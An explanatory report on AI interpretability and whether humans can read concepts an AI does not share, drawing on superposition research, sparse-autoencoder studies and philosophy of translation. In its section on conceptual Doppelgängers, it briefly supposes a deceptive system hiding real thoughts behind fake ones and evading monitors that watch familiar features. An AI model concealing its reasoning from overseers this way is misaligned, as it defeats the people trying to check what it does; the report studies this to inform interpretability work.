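# Whether humans can interpret the internal representations of an AI that does not think like them

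## What it means to read a system's internal states

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside an AI system rather than its outputs. Most current systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose parameters an automatic training process adjusts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people choose how such a network learns, but not what it learns. They can still inspect every number in the network, change any of them and run it again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to a physicist being able to see and move every particle at will. But the numbers have no labels to explain what they mean, so researchers mostly try to match them to concepts people already have, such as a dog, the colour red or words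 of praise. The question for this report is how far that approach can go when a system works with concepts that people do not share.

An AI's internal states can represent a concept that English can describe in a sentence but has no word for. DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, learned from a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke its internal states down into 32,000 recurring patterns and examined which of them matter most when a simple classifier uses those states to name the object in a picture. For rabbits, one of the top three patterns was active almost everywhere except on the rabbit. "Background" would be the wrong name for it, because the pattern vanished from the background too once the rabbit was gone. Foxes and cats had similar patterns. The paper calls them "Elsewhere" concepts and glosses them as "not the object, but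 the object exists".

### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network works in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its parameters, usually applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes a new list on. The list at one layer for a given input is called an activation, and each position in the list is called a neuron. In the version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied, the list has 768 numbers.

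Transformers, the type of network behind both DINOv2 and today's language models, split an input into pieces called tokens and convert each one to numbers. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and usually a small square patch in an image. Every token has its own activation at every layer, and the layers pass information between tokens, so the activation for a patch of grass can contain information about a rabbit several patches away.

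Just as two numbers locate a point on a plane, an activation made of 768 numbers locates a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons, such as a lot of one, a little of another and a negative amount of a third. The rabbit's "Elsewhere" pattern is a direction. To measure how strongly an activation points along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the products. When a method treats a direction as one unit of meaning, researchers usually call it a feature. The idea that many concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis with good support and known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

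Researchers have tried interpreting neurons one at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several things that have no obvious connection, which is why they look at directions instead. Something similar happens in brains. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes a human neuron, famous for responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, that also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The usual explanation for artificial networks is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

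Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and must represent red, green and blue. One neuron per colour would leave one colour out. Instead, let the three colours be three directions spread evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart: red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). A mixture is the sum of its parts. Multiplying and adding as above then gives a reading for each colour:

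| Colours present | Activation | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the negative readings to zero recovers a single colour perfectly. Two colours are identified correctly, but at half strength. When all three are present, the readings cancel and nothing is recovered. Some different colours also produce the same activation, such as a dark red at one-third strength and a salmon pink made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once. The first neuron has a value of −0.5 for both green and blue, so nobody could tell them apart from that neuron alone, although their directions separate them easily.

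With more dimensions, features can share them with less overlap. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, the three colour directions overlap by 0.5. For 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 0.036, according to a standard bound that Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite. Reaching that minimum would require evenly spread directions, but Fel and colleagues found DINOv2's directions clustered, with some pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. The remaining overlap causes interference, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, notes that a stored feature is useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite that interference.

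*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from a team at the AI company Anthropic, showed that small trained networks do this, sometimes in triangles like the one above. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. If it is true, we would expect to find neurons with several unrelated meanings, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can also arise in networks that have enough room.

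### Detecting, labelling and predicting

Someone who reports finding "the deception feature" in a model could be making any of several claims, which are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim one can make about a system's internal states is detection, which means that some element (a neuron, a direction or a larger piece of internal structure) recurs and behaves as a unit. A stronger claim is that a certain label fits the element. The strongest is that one can predict what the element will cause in new situations, including ones quite unlike those that suggested the label. Prediction is the standard that matters here, since people usually look inside a system to learn what it will do in situations nobody has tested.

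Finding features in a model's activations has become fairly routine. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, find them by the thousand, and Fel and colleagues used one on DINOv2. Labeling the features is harder. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of work at Anthropic, observes that the company's researchers describe many features as matching human concepts while granting that others are not interpretable. Researchers then need a way to tell which are which, and some account of how the uninterpretable features affect the rest. The labels often come from a second language model, which looks at texts that activate a feature and writes a description. That description can be entirely correct about when the feature is active and still not explain what the feature does to the output.

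The label people give a learned concept is often not quite correct. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined a very simple concept, "starts with the letter b", and its equivalents for the rest of the alphabet, across 36 sparse autoencoders. The learned concept approximately equaled the human one in only 5% of the 936 cases. In 55%, it covered nearly all the right tokens but was broader, typically 2.7 times as large, so "has the letter near the start" would be a better description. The learned concept for b also left out Indonesian verbs beginning with *ber-*, apparently because the language model represents their first letter only weakly. Ordinary scores did not reveal the mismatch. Someone who relied on the label would be right most of the time but would have no warning of when it would be wrong.

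Predicting behaviour from a label takes a different kind of evidence than assigning the label. An activation can contain information that the network does not use, so researchers intervene by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues stress that even this is not conclusive, because an effect confirmed in one setting may not carry over to another. For instance, researchers have found a direction in a language model's activations that they can use to make it more or less likely to refuse requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that the experiment would not affect.

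The rabbit's "Elsewhere" direction shows that these achievements don't always come together. The researchers detected the direction, but the first label that comes to mind failed when they removed the rabbit. A heatmap of where the direction is active would have encouraged that mistake by suggesting that the classifier relies on the background. The longer gloss survives the test, but what the direction contributes to the classification is less clear. Fel and colleagues suggest only that it may help to outline the object or mark a contrast with its surroundings. In other cases, researchers may be able to say what an element will cause without having a word for it. For a concept that humans lack, that might be the most they can hope for at first, and it would be more useful than a familiar but misleading word.

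### The concepts humans have and the concepts machines have

In *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 ICLR keynote, Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim argued that people need a language that lets them learn from AI systems. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the picture that goes with this argument, which shows two overlapping circles, and labels one H, for what humans know, and the other M, for what a machine knows. The overlap is what both know. Schut and colleagues think interpretability research has mostly tried to fit all of M into the overlap, with limited success.

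"Concept" needs a broad definition here, because a definition limited to human concepts would exclude any that only the machine has. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. They add that most research has focused on concepts humans readily understand.

The circles probably make the overlap look cleaner than it is. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts humans and machines seem to share would differ on inspection. Their example is a single neuron, found by OpenAI researchers in 2017, that became known as the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and his colleagues would label it "sentiment" with a small M attached, to show that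 it is a machine's concept with some resemblance to the human one. The letter experiments support this view, at least for letters.

An alien concept, in the broad sense, is any concept in the part of M that lies outside H, meaning one that a system uses and humans do not have. People may be able to learn some of these concepts. In a talk called *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim compares the situation to explaining the Korean word *jeong* to a foreigner. The word names an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and grows only with time, and Kim would have to explain a good deal of Korean culture to convey it properly. The listener starts without the concept but can acquire it with enough help.

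Other concepts might be impossible for any human to understand, even with help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" only for these, a narrower usage than the one above. They argue that if such concepts exist and are central to how a model works, interpretability may be fundamentally limited. They call the contrary view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, though they may need time, good explanations and external memory aids. They state this as a conjecture and do not argue that it is true.

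Lacking a concept and being unable to grasp it are hard for people to tell apart, because both look like incomprehension. What someone can grasp also depends on what they already know. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best on tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. A chess concept that a grandmaster could learn this way would be hopeless for a beginner. One person's failure to understand a concept, or even a whole research team's, is therefore weak evidence that nobody ever could.

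### How human-like are language models?

The systems people most want to read today are language models, which learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. People wrote that text using human concepts, and those concepts are useful for predicting it, so there is good reason to expect a large overlap with H. In this respect, a language model is much less foreign than a system trained without any human data.

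A person reading the word "better" sees letters, but a language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary and first converts each into a list of numbers. The model has to learn spelling indirectly, which may be part of why it represents even a concept as plain as "starts with b" unevenly.

Words can also acquire uses that no human gave them. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) invented a new word for Google's small model Gemma. They adjusted only the numbers that represent the word, until using it to describe the answer they wanted produced single-sentence replies. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then tried this ordinary English word, adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions. Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Those of Gemini 2.5 Flash,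 a larger Google model that had no part in the training, shrank from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

This was an informal experiment, and since both models come from Google, it is hard to know how far the quirk extends. It is also a mild case, because the usage makes some sense in hindsight (an answer that lacks things is short) and anyone can learn it in a minute. Even so, it would have been hard to predict from a dictionary.

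Developers also train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers or actions, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The model may reach high scores by using concepts that people have written about, but nothing in this procedure requires it to. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in a program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

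Human concepts are also tied to the rest of human life. Kim remarks in the same talk that people and machines do not share even basic things, such as having families and wanting to survive. In a person, hunger is connected to a stomach, to irritability and to looking for food. A language model has been trained on more text about hunger than any person has read, and it can use the word correctly. But it has no body for its version of the concept to act on, so any effects that version has come through other connections.

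## Why an element's effects depend on its context

Hunger is one case of a more general problem. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher who writes online as tsvibt, has argued in a series of essays that people understand each other's thoughts largely because those thoughts occur in similar mental contexts. The context inside an AI system could be very different, so researchers might find an element there, recognise it correctly and still be wrong about its effects.

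Benson-Tilsen's word for these surroundings is context. An element's context is everything else in the system and around it that determines what the element does, including whatever feeds into it and whatever uses it. (Engineers also use "context" for the text a language model is reading, which is a different thing.)

### Sharing a belief with Alice

In *Gemini modeling* (2022), Benson-Tilsen compares understanding a tree with understanding a woman called Alice. To predict where a tree will fall, a person might think about its shape and weight and where the cut goes. Alice usually has Cheerios for breakfast. One morning she comes downstairs but doesn't get out a bowl or go to the cupboard. When she sees green bananas on the counter, she gets the bowl, the milk and the Cheerios. She had probably thought the Cheerios had run out, then realised from the bananas that Bob had been shopping and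 concluded that there would be Cheerios after all.

An observer reaches that explanation by imagining that they thought the Cheerios were gone and then learned otherwise, and finding that they would have done what Alice did. The belief "there are Cheerios in the cupboard" now exists in two minds, with roughly the same grammar and implications in each. By contrast, the observer may have a good idea of the tree's weight, but that idea is an abstraction, separate from the tree's wood, roots and termites.

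Benson-Tilsen calls what the observer does with Alice "gemini modeling", after the Latin for twins. It means understanding an element by having a twin of it in one's own mind, in a similar context. This is narrower than empathy, since someone can imitate a silly friend by acting sillier without sharing any of the friend's particular thoughts.

The twin is useful only if the observer's mind treats it as Alice's does. The same sentence about Cheerios would not lead someone to pour a bowl if their mind never drew conclusions or had no interest in breakfast. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with a human gene. In a laboratory machine that copies DNA, the gene's full sequence is present, but it does none of what it does in a person. A bacterium can sometimes make the right protein from it, but many human genes contain stretches that human cells cut out and bacteria do not. A mouse embryo provides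 much more of the original context, because other genes can regulate the human gene and its protein can contribute to the animal's physiology. Some context is still missing, because the gene did not evolve in mice.

The gene example also shows that gemini modeling comes in degrees. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with a replica of a car's engine. Someone could run the replica on a workbench, but putting it in another car would be better because it would get realistic vibrations, air flow and heat.

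Philosophers have a similar idea called simulation theory, which holds that people often work out what others think by reproducing their mental states in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal established the modern version in 1986, and Gordon traces the idea to David Hume and Adam Smith. Gordon and Heal were criticising the "theory-theory", which holds that people predict each other by applying general knowledge about minds, more as they would predict what a tree will do. The dispute has gone on for decades, and *Folk Psychology* (2011) concludes that simulation theory is very implausible on the available evidence.

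Benson-Tilsen's argument would probably hold even if people do predict each other with a theory. They would have built and tested that theory on human minds, so someone would still have to show that it works on other kinds of minds.

### When the contexts differ

An element E has a context C in the system, and an observer's mind can give it a context C′. If C′ is close enough to C, the observer can predict E's effects in the system by thinking about E and seeing what follows. Otherwise, E has different effects in the observer's mind than in the system, and the prediction fails even though the observer identified E correctly.

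For example, suppose a system contains an element h and one piece of context c, and its output is h times c. Each of the two is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other.

| h | c | Output |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Someone who can read h perfectly but knows nothing about c will predict the output correctly 50% of the time, while someone who knows both will always be right. Experimenting on h doesn't solve this problem by itself. Flipping h always flips the output, which shows that h matters, but setting h to +1 instead of −1 raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so the average effect is zero.

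Suppose the observer fills in the missing context from their own mind, assuming a value c′ and predicting h times c′. The prediction is right exactly when c′ equals c, so if the two match 90% of the time, the observer is right 90% of the time. Accuracy falls as the context has more parts. Suppose the output is h multiplied by n separate context values, and the observer gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. Two mistakes cancel out, so the prediction is right exactly when the number of mistakes is even, which has a probability of (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2. That is 95% for one context value, about 80% for five, 67% for ten and barely above 50% for fifty.

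Multiplication is the worst case, however. If the output is instead the majority among h and two context values, knowing h alone gives 75% accuracy, because the output differs from h only when both context values do. If h has three votes and each context value has one, the context never affects the output. So people can agree that effects depend on context and still disagree about whether this is a serious problem for a particular element, which they can settle only by examining the system itself.

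Benson-Tilsen illustrates context dependence with computer code. A piece of code can start behaving differently because a function it calls has changed. Its consequences also depend on the code that calls it. For example, a program that displays a room's temperature might be changed to control a furnace with that number. The function that reports the temperature could stay the same, so reading it more carefully would not reveal the difference.

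A belief's effects can also change when the rest of the mind changes. Suppose a mind accepts sentences one at a time and doesn't care whether they contradict each other. If it later starts rejecting contradictions, accepting a sentence commits it to much more than before. Benson-Tilsen thinks the sentences then have a different kind of meaning, even though their words haven't changed.

### How alienness compounds

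In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023), Benson-Tilsen applies this to a mind that keeps acquiring ideas that humans don't have. The new ideas are hard for people to understand, and they also become part of the context of older ideas, including ones that people did understand. An observer who was right about a familiar element can therefore become wrong about it when something else in the mind changes. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the difficulty compounds, because each additional alien element makes the context of every other element more alien.

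He compares an observer of such a mind to an outsider listening to set theorists, the mathematicians who study infinite collections. The outsider hears them talk about "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom", and can tell from the way they use words that they are reasoning about something. But the outsider can't check the reasoning, which may rest on unstated premises, or work out its most important implications. A perfect transcript wouldn't help much. If the set theorists invented a powerful new way of thinking that first appeared in their work on sets, the outsider wouldn't notice.

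People might acquire some of a foreign mind's background, just as an outsider can study set theory. Benson-Tilsen thinks rapid change in that mind would make this harder. A mind that goes far beyond human knowledge in a reasonable time has to change quickly, so the context of its elements would shift faster than anything does in a human mind. Its elements would also have to be suited to such rapid change, which might itself make them unlike human ones.

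This is the most speculative step in the argument. In the essay, Benson-Tilsen supports it with reasoning and analogies but does not measure how quickly familiar elements become unreadable as a system learns. The rapid change also matters less for a neural network whose parameters stay fixed after training, because researchers can study it for as long as they like. They would still face whatever alien context it acquired during training, and would have to recheck their findings on the next version.

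Another essay by Benson-Tilsen, *Explicitness* (2023), gives a reason to think growth might sometimes help. He calls an element explicit when other elements in the mind can use it wherever that would be suitable. As an element becomes more explicit, its connections come closer to the full set it could have. He thinks this full set is much the same for many minds, so a more explicit element should generally be easier to gemini model. He allows that this might stop being true if two minds' ways of thinking kept moving apart.

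### Elements nobody has finished or stated

Some elements are also never finished. One example is a mind's understanding of itself, because the mind has more to understand whenever it grows. Benson-Tilsen calls such elements essentially provisional, meaning they are by nature always open to revision. An observer who understands one today may have to keep revising that understanding in the same ways the mind revises the element.

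People often know what something can do without knowing how it works. A homeowner may know that a plumber can fix a broken shutoff valve but can't soundproof a room, and for most purposes that is enough. But if the plumber learns something new that combines with their old skills, the homeowner's knowledge will be out of date, and they can't use it to work out what else the plumber can now do.

Asking the system to explain itself would reveal only what it can express, and Benson-Tilsen points out that minds use a lot of structure that they can't state. Mathematicians did this with the axiom of choice, the assumption that one can pick an item from each of infinitely many collections even with no rule for picking. Georg Cantor made infinitely many arbitrary choices in a proof without recognising that no rule could specify them. Other mathematicians increasingly did the same, unaware that they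 were assuming anything, until Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom. If asked to list their assumptions before then, they would have left this one out, even when answering honestly.

Once Zermelo had stated the axiom, people could ask which theorems needed it, and some mathematicians rejected it. So making an unstated element explicit may also change the mind that uses it. Group theory developed in a similar way. Évariste Galois studied ways of rearranging the solutions of an equation, and Felix Klein studied transformations of geometric spaces. Mathematicians later recognised the structure these had in common and built a general theory on it. Someone could have understood each subject correctly on its own and still not have foreseen that theory.

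### Several elements for one subject

Before they merged, those two branches of mathematics were a mild example of what Benson-Tilsen calls conceptual Doppelgängers, distinct elements that serve some of the same functions in a mind (*The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, 2022). Before people realised that the morning star and the evening star were the same object, someone could have had a separate concept for each. A person may have one idea of a subject for press conferences and a different one for making decisions. Someone with a certain kind of brain damage may sincerely report being unable to see a coffee cup and then reach straight for its handle.

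People who monitor a system by watching the elements they recognise can miss what it is doing, because even a perfect understanding of one element doesn't reveal how many others represent the same thing. Suppose researchers find a system's "coffee cup" element and see that it is inactive. The system could still be planning to move the cup, by calculating a path for an object of a certain shape and density that it never connects with coffee.

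Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers might catch a close copy by looking for elements that carry the same information. For example, a deceptive system might keep a set of real thoughts behind a matching set of fake ones. A Doppelgänger could be much harder to find if it were spread across many other skills, or if the system rebuilt it from parts when needed. He also expects that punishing a mind for thinking about a subject would by default produce Doppelgängers, because the mind would shift to the nearest way of understanding the world that wasn't punished.

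Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something a little like this in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they asked the model to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out what colour bananas are and then compare the result with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence that it did.

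The researchers found two kinds of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Some, which they called concordance heads, were more active when the colour suited the banana, while others, the discordance heads, were more active when the colour was wrong, as in a version of the question that asked about red. To test this, the researchers took the question about yellow and weakened a feature for yellow and strengthened one for red in the information going into these heads. Claude's answer changed from yes to no.

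The same heads appeared to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Claude seemed to use features for numbers spaced five apart to check that the second number should be 5. Again, there was no clear sign that it did the addition and compared the totals. People do something similar when they reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying, because the answer is obviously far too big.

Kamath and colleagues read these results, along with earlier work on other models, as evidence that language models use different mechanisms to produce an answer and to check one. The part of Claude that supplies "yellow" when someone asks what color bananas are may therefore be separate from the part that judges "bananas are yellow" to be true. People would normally expect one part to do both, so someone who had understood or altered only one could be wrong about the other.

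This is a fairly mild Doppelgänger, though, because the checking heads use Claude's ordinary features for bananas and for yellow. Someone watching those features would still notice that the subject had come up. The researchers call their account of the heads preliminary and don't yet know how many kinds of statement the heads can check.

Another experiment in the same study suggests how overlapping elements can mislead people. Claude had to complete a passage about an Aunt Sally by repeating her name, and the researchers interfered with the heads that let it do so. They had to change roughly 3–10% of all its heads to get their result, but fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' behaviour fixed. They suspect that when one head is disrupted, later ones compensate. If so, seeing no change after disabling an element would be poor evidence that it had been doing nothing. Kamath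 and colleagues also warn that their names for heads describe what those heads do on the prompt studied, and that the same heads probably do other things on other prompts.

### How far the argument goes

An element's effects almost certainly depend on its context. The code example shows that this can happen, and in a neural network each number affects the output only through the calculations that come after it. Some experiments also support the existence of overlapping mechanisms. But none of this establishes whether context differs so much between people and AI systems that human understanding fails.

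Not every difference in context prevents understanding, or people couldn't understand each other. Alice's observer can understand why she went to the cupboard without sharing her childhood memories or her opinion of Bob. Philosophers have met the problem of differing contexts in meaning holism, the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on each other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Meaning Holism*). *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence, 1998) explains that on a strong version of holism, a small change anywhere is likely to alter meanings everywhere, so two people would probably never mean the same thing.

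In *Holism*, Block (1998) reports one reply, which is to ask how similar two meanings are instead of whether they are the same. Benson-Tilsen can easily accept this, since he requires only a "sufficiently similar" context and treats gemini modeling as a matter of degree, though accepting it makes the argument less sweeping. According to molecularism, a middle position in the philosophy of language, a word's meaning depends on those of a few others, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". If the elements of an AI system are like that, a person may need to learn only a small part of an alien context to understand one of them, but may need to learn most of it if each element depends on thousands of others.

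People may also not need to hold the context in their heads. Benson-Tilsen notes that someone could predict how a tree will fall by cutting down a similar tree. Researchers can do better with an AI system, because they can run the system itself and so give an element its real context without understanding that context. But they learn only what happens in the situations they try. Benson-Tilsen leaves open how far an observer could get with a context that is easier to acquire than the whole mind's, so his argument is better read as describing a difficulty than as proving that people can't succeed.

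Some elements, which Benson-Tilsen calls convergent, may also mean much the same thing in very different contexts. Alice's belief about Cheerios is fairly convergent because it can be true or false, and any mind that cares about truth must treat it in broadly similar ways. An engine, by contrast, doesn't adapt to its surroundings, so a replica needs the right conditions around it. Experiments would have to show whether different AI systems arrive at the same concepts as humans. If they do, the argument will apply much less to those concepts.

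A system's beliefs can follow regularities even when they are unpredictable. An observer may not know what probability a system assigns to rain, but if the system reasons well about probability, its probabilities for rain and for no rain should add up to about 1. Benson-Tilsen warns that such regularities depend on many elements, and that a mind that can modify itself might change some of those elements.

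He also accepts that an observer can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, keeps revising his view of a position as he has new ideas. A weaker player has little hope of guessing his moves but can still be fairly confident that he will win. Similarly, a simple and perfect chess program may search a vast number of positions that nobody could follow, but people can know it will win any position that can be won.

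Everyone knows that Kasparov wants to win and which positions count as winning. If people knew that an AI system ultimately wanted only one particular thing, they could similarly predict where its new ideas would lead without understanding them. But a system's aims are among the things researchers would like to find by looking inside it. Its behaviour may not reveal them, because minds with very different aims can share many intermediate goals.

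## Whether some concepts could be impossible for humans to express

An observer can express Alice's belief about breakfast with the sentence "There are Cheerios in the cupboard." But an AI system might have internal states that no sentence in any human language can express. Philosophers discussed a similar possibility long before modern AI by imagining speakers whose language nobody else understands, and some have since applied those arguments to AI systems.

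### The linguist and the rabbit

In 1960 the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate the language of a people who have never met an outsider. The linguist has no interpreter or dictionary and knows no related language. Quine called this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. The linguist must also work out which reply means agreement. The speaker usually answers "evet" or "yok", and one probably means yes and the other no. When the linguist repeats the speaker's own remarks, the speaker mostly answers "evet", so "evet" probably means yes.

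Suppose the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?" The word could still mean an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because these are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't show which meaning is right, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts and at its current stage.

The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes rules out "rabbit part" only if the linguist has translated "the same as" correctly. If that expression means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker has agreed only that the two parts belong to one rabbit. Quine thought a translator could always make compensating changes like this, so several incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say. He called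 this the indeterminacy of translation. He thought some expressions leave less room for it. The linguist can identify a word for "not", for example, because adding it to a short sentence turns agreement into disagreement.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who study AI systems to Quine's linguist. The comparison fits the "Elsewhere" pattern that researchers found in DINOv2. They could show that the pattern didn't mean "background" by removing the rabbit from the picture, but they couldn't remove the rabbit and leave its attached parts in place.

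This kind of indeterminacy may be fairly harmless in practice. Quine's rival translation manuals agree about everything speakers would say, so someone who only wants to predict the speakers can use any of them. Labels that agree on the cases tested so far but differ on new ones, such as "starts with b" and "has b near the start", are a greater risk.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

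The American philosopher Donald Davidson built on Quine's work to ask whether a language could be completely untranslatable. Many thinkers had suggested that different cultures or periods have different conceptual schemes (systems of categories for understanding experience), and that people might be unable to translate one scheme into another. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that nobody can make sense of the idea of a scheme that is completely untranslatable into ours.

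People would have to recognise schemes without translating them before they could call one untranslatable. One suggestion is that a scheme is whatever organises the world. Davidson replies that nobody can organise a closet without arranging the things in it. To say that a foreign scheme organises the world differently, people would have to identify some of the things it organises, and then they could translate much of it.

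Another suggestion is that a scheme is whatever fits the evidence. Davidson thinks that fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. But he doubts that people understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation. For example, an English speaker would say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, which already translates it.

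Perhaps people could learn indirectly of a language they could not translate. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though no English speaker could. Davidson asks how anyone would know that the Saturnians were translating. If the Saturnians said so, English speakers would have reason to wonder whether they had understood Saturnian correctly.

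Davidson also argues from how interpretation works. Suppose a ketch sails by, and a friend with good eyesight says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two boats look alike, but a yawl's rear mast is further back. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, but more likely uses "yawl" a little differently. An observer needs some idea of what the friend believes to work out what the friend means, and vice versa. With a complete stranger, the interpreter knows neither, and can only begin by assuming that the stranger is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson considers this assumption necessary for understanding anyone, and concludes that interpreters could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from their own.

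That conclusion still allows for individual alien concepts. Davidson accepts that one language may have a term that nothing in another language matches, and that people can make sense of such gaps when they can translate most of the rest. This partial failure matters most for AI because a language model could share nearly all its concepts with humans and still make an important decision using one that humans lack.

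Davidson's argument is also about what counts as a language or a scheme, and an internal state can affect what a system does without being either. If people decided that an untranslatable pattern in a network was not a concept, they would still want to know its effects. The principle of charity may also be a poor guide to a system that knows more than its interpreters do. They would start by assuming that it mostly agrees with them, and could mistake something it had discovered for something they already believed.

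### Alien content and alien metasemantics

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie who applies for a mortgage. An AI system called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. When Lucie asks what the 550 means, the bank says it represents her creditworthiness. She then asks what makes it mean that. The bank can show her the calculation, but this is only a long series of multiplications and additions. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation instead.

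The number's content is what it means. Metasemantics is the study of why signs, such as words or this number, have the meanings they do. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) argues that an AI system could differ from humans in what its signs mean or in why they mean it.

One thought experiment about alien content involves a community where people have started dying younger. To find out why, researchers give an AI system a vast amount of data, including medical records, weather reports and crime statistics. It identifies a cause and gives some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as examples. These might all be connected to an unknown parasite, which people could name. But the cause might not fit any category people have, such as disease or violence, and then they would struggle even to work out what sort of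 thing to look for.

In that example, people at least know that the system has found a category, and might learn it from enough examples. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an AI system that makes maps and keeps redesigning its methods. It might merge place, time and politics into one layout, with symbols whose meanings all depend on each other, until nobody could recognise the result as a map.

Alien metasemantics is harder to picture. According to a well-known theory of names, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. Other theories appeal to what speakers intend or to the conventions they share. An AI system may have no intentions and take part in no conventions, so if its outputs mean anything, their meaning may come from something else. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was trained partly on a web archive called Common Crawl. Cappelen and Dever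 speculate that what "snow is white" means when GPT-3 produces it might depend on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text. A system's outputs could also get familiar meanings in an alien way, or alien meanings in a familiar way. A system could produce the English sentence "Lucie is high risk" without that output meaning that Lucie is high risk.

This seems to allow almost anything to have a meaning. Someone might insist that the position of the quartz crystals in a pet rock means that it's snowing. Cappelen and Dever respond by comparing meaning to an economic recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so a society with no banks or jobs could have one if barter declined, but not merely because everybody needed a haircut. Similarly, they would first ask what meanings do, such as explaining actions and letting people judge whether reasoning is sound. They would then ask whether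 the proposed facts about a system could give its states that role. The position of the crystals couldn't give the rock's states that role.

### Bridges and new words

Radical translation might not work on a system like this. Interpreters might see that it sorts objects intelligently but find that none of their own categories sort them the same way. The method also relies on beliefs, desires or rational action, and the system may have none of these. Cappelen and Dever think people could still communicate with it, at least loosely, through what they call bridging and integration.

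Bridging means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one without being identical to it. A similar content may be enough, since two people who use the same name probably never understand it in quite the same way. A partial one may also help, just as describing a painting conveys some of what it shows. In other cases, people can look for a content that plays a similar role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, while "I am in pain" is a statement that can be true or false. Someone who took every "ouch" to mean "I am in pain" would be slightly wrong about its meaning but would understand the speaker well enough.

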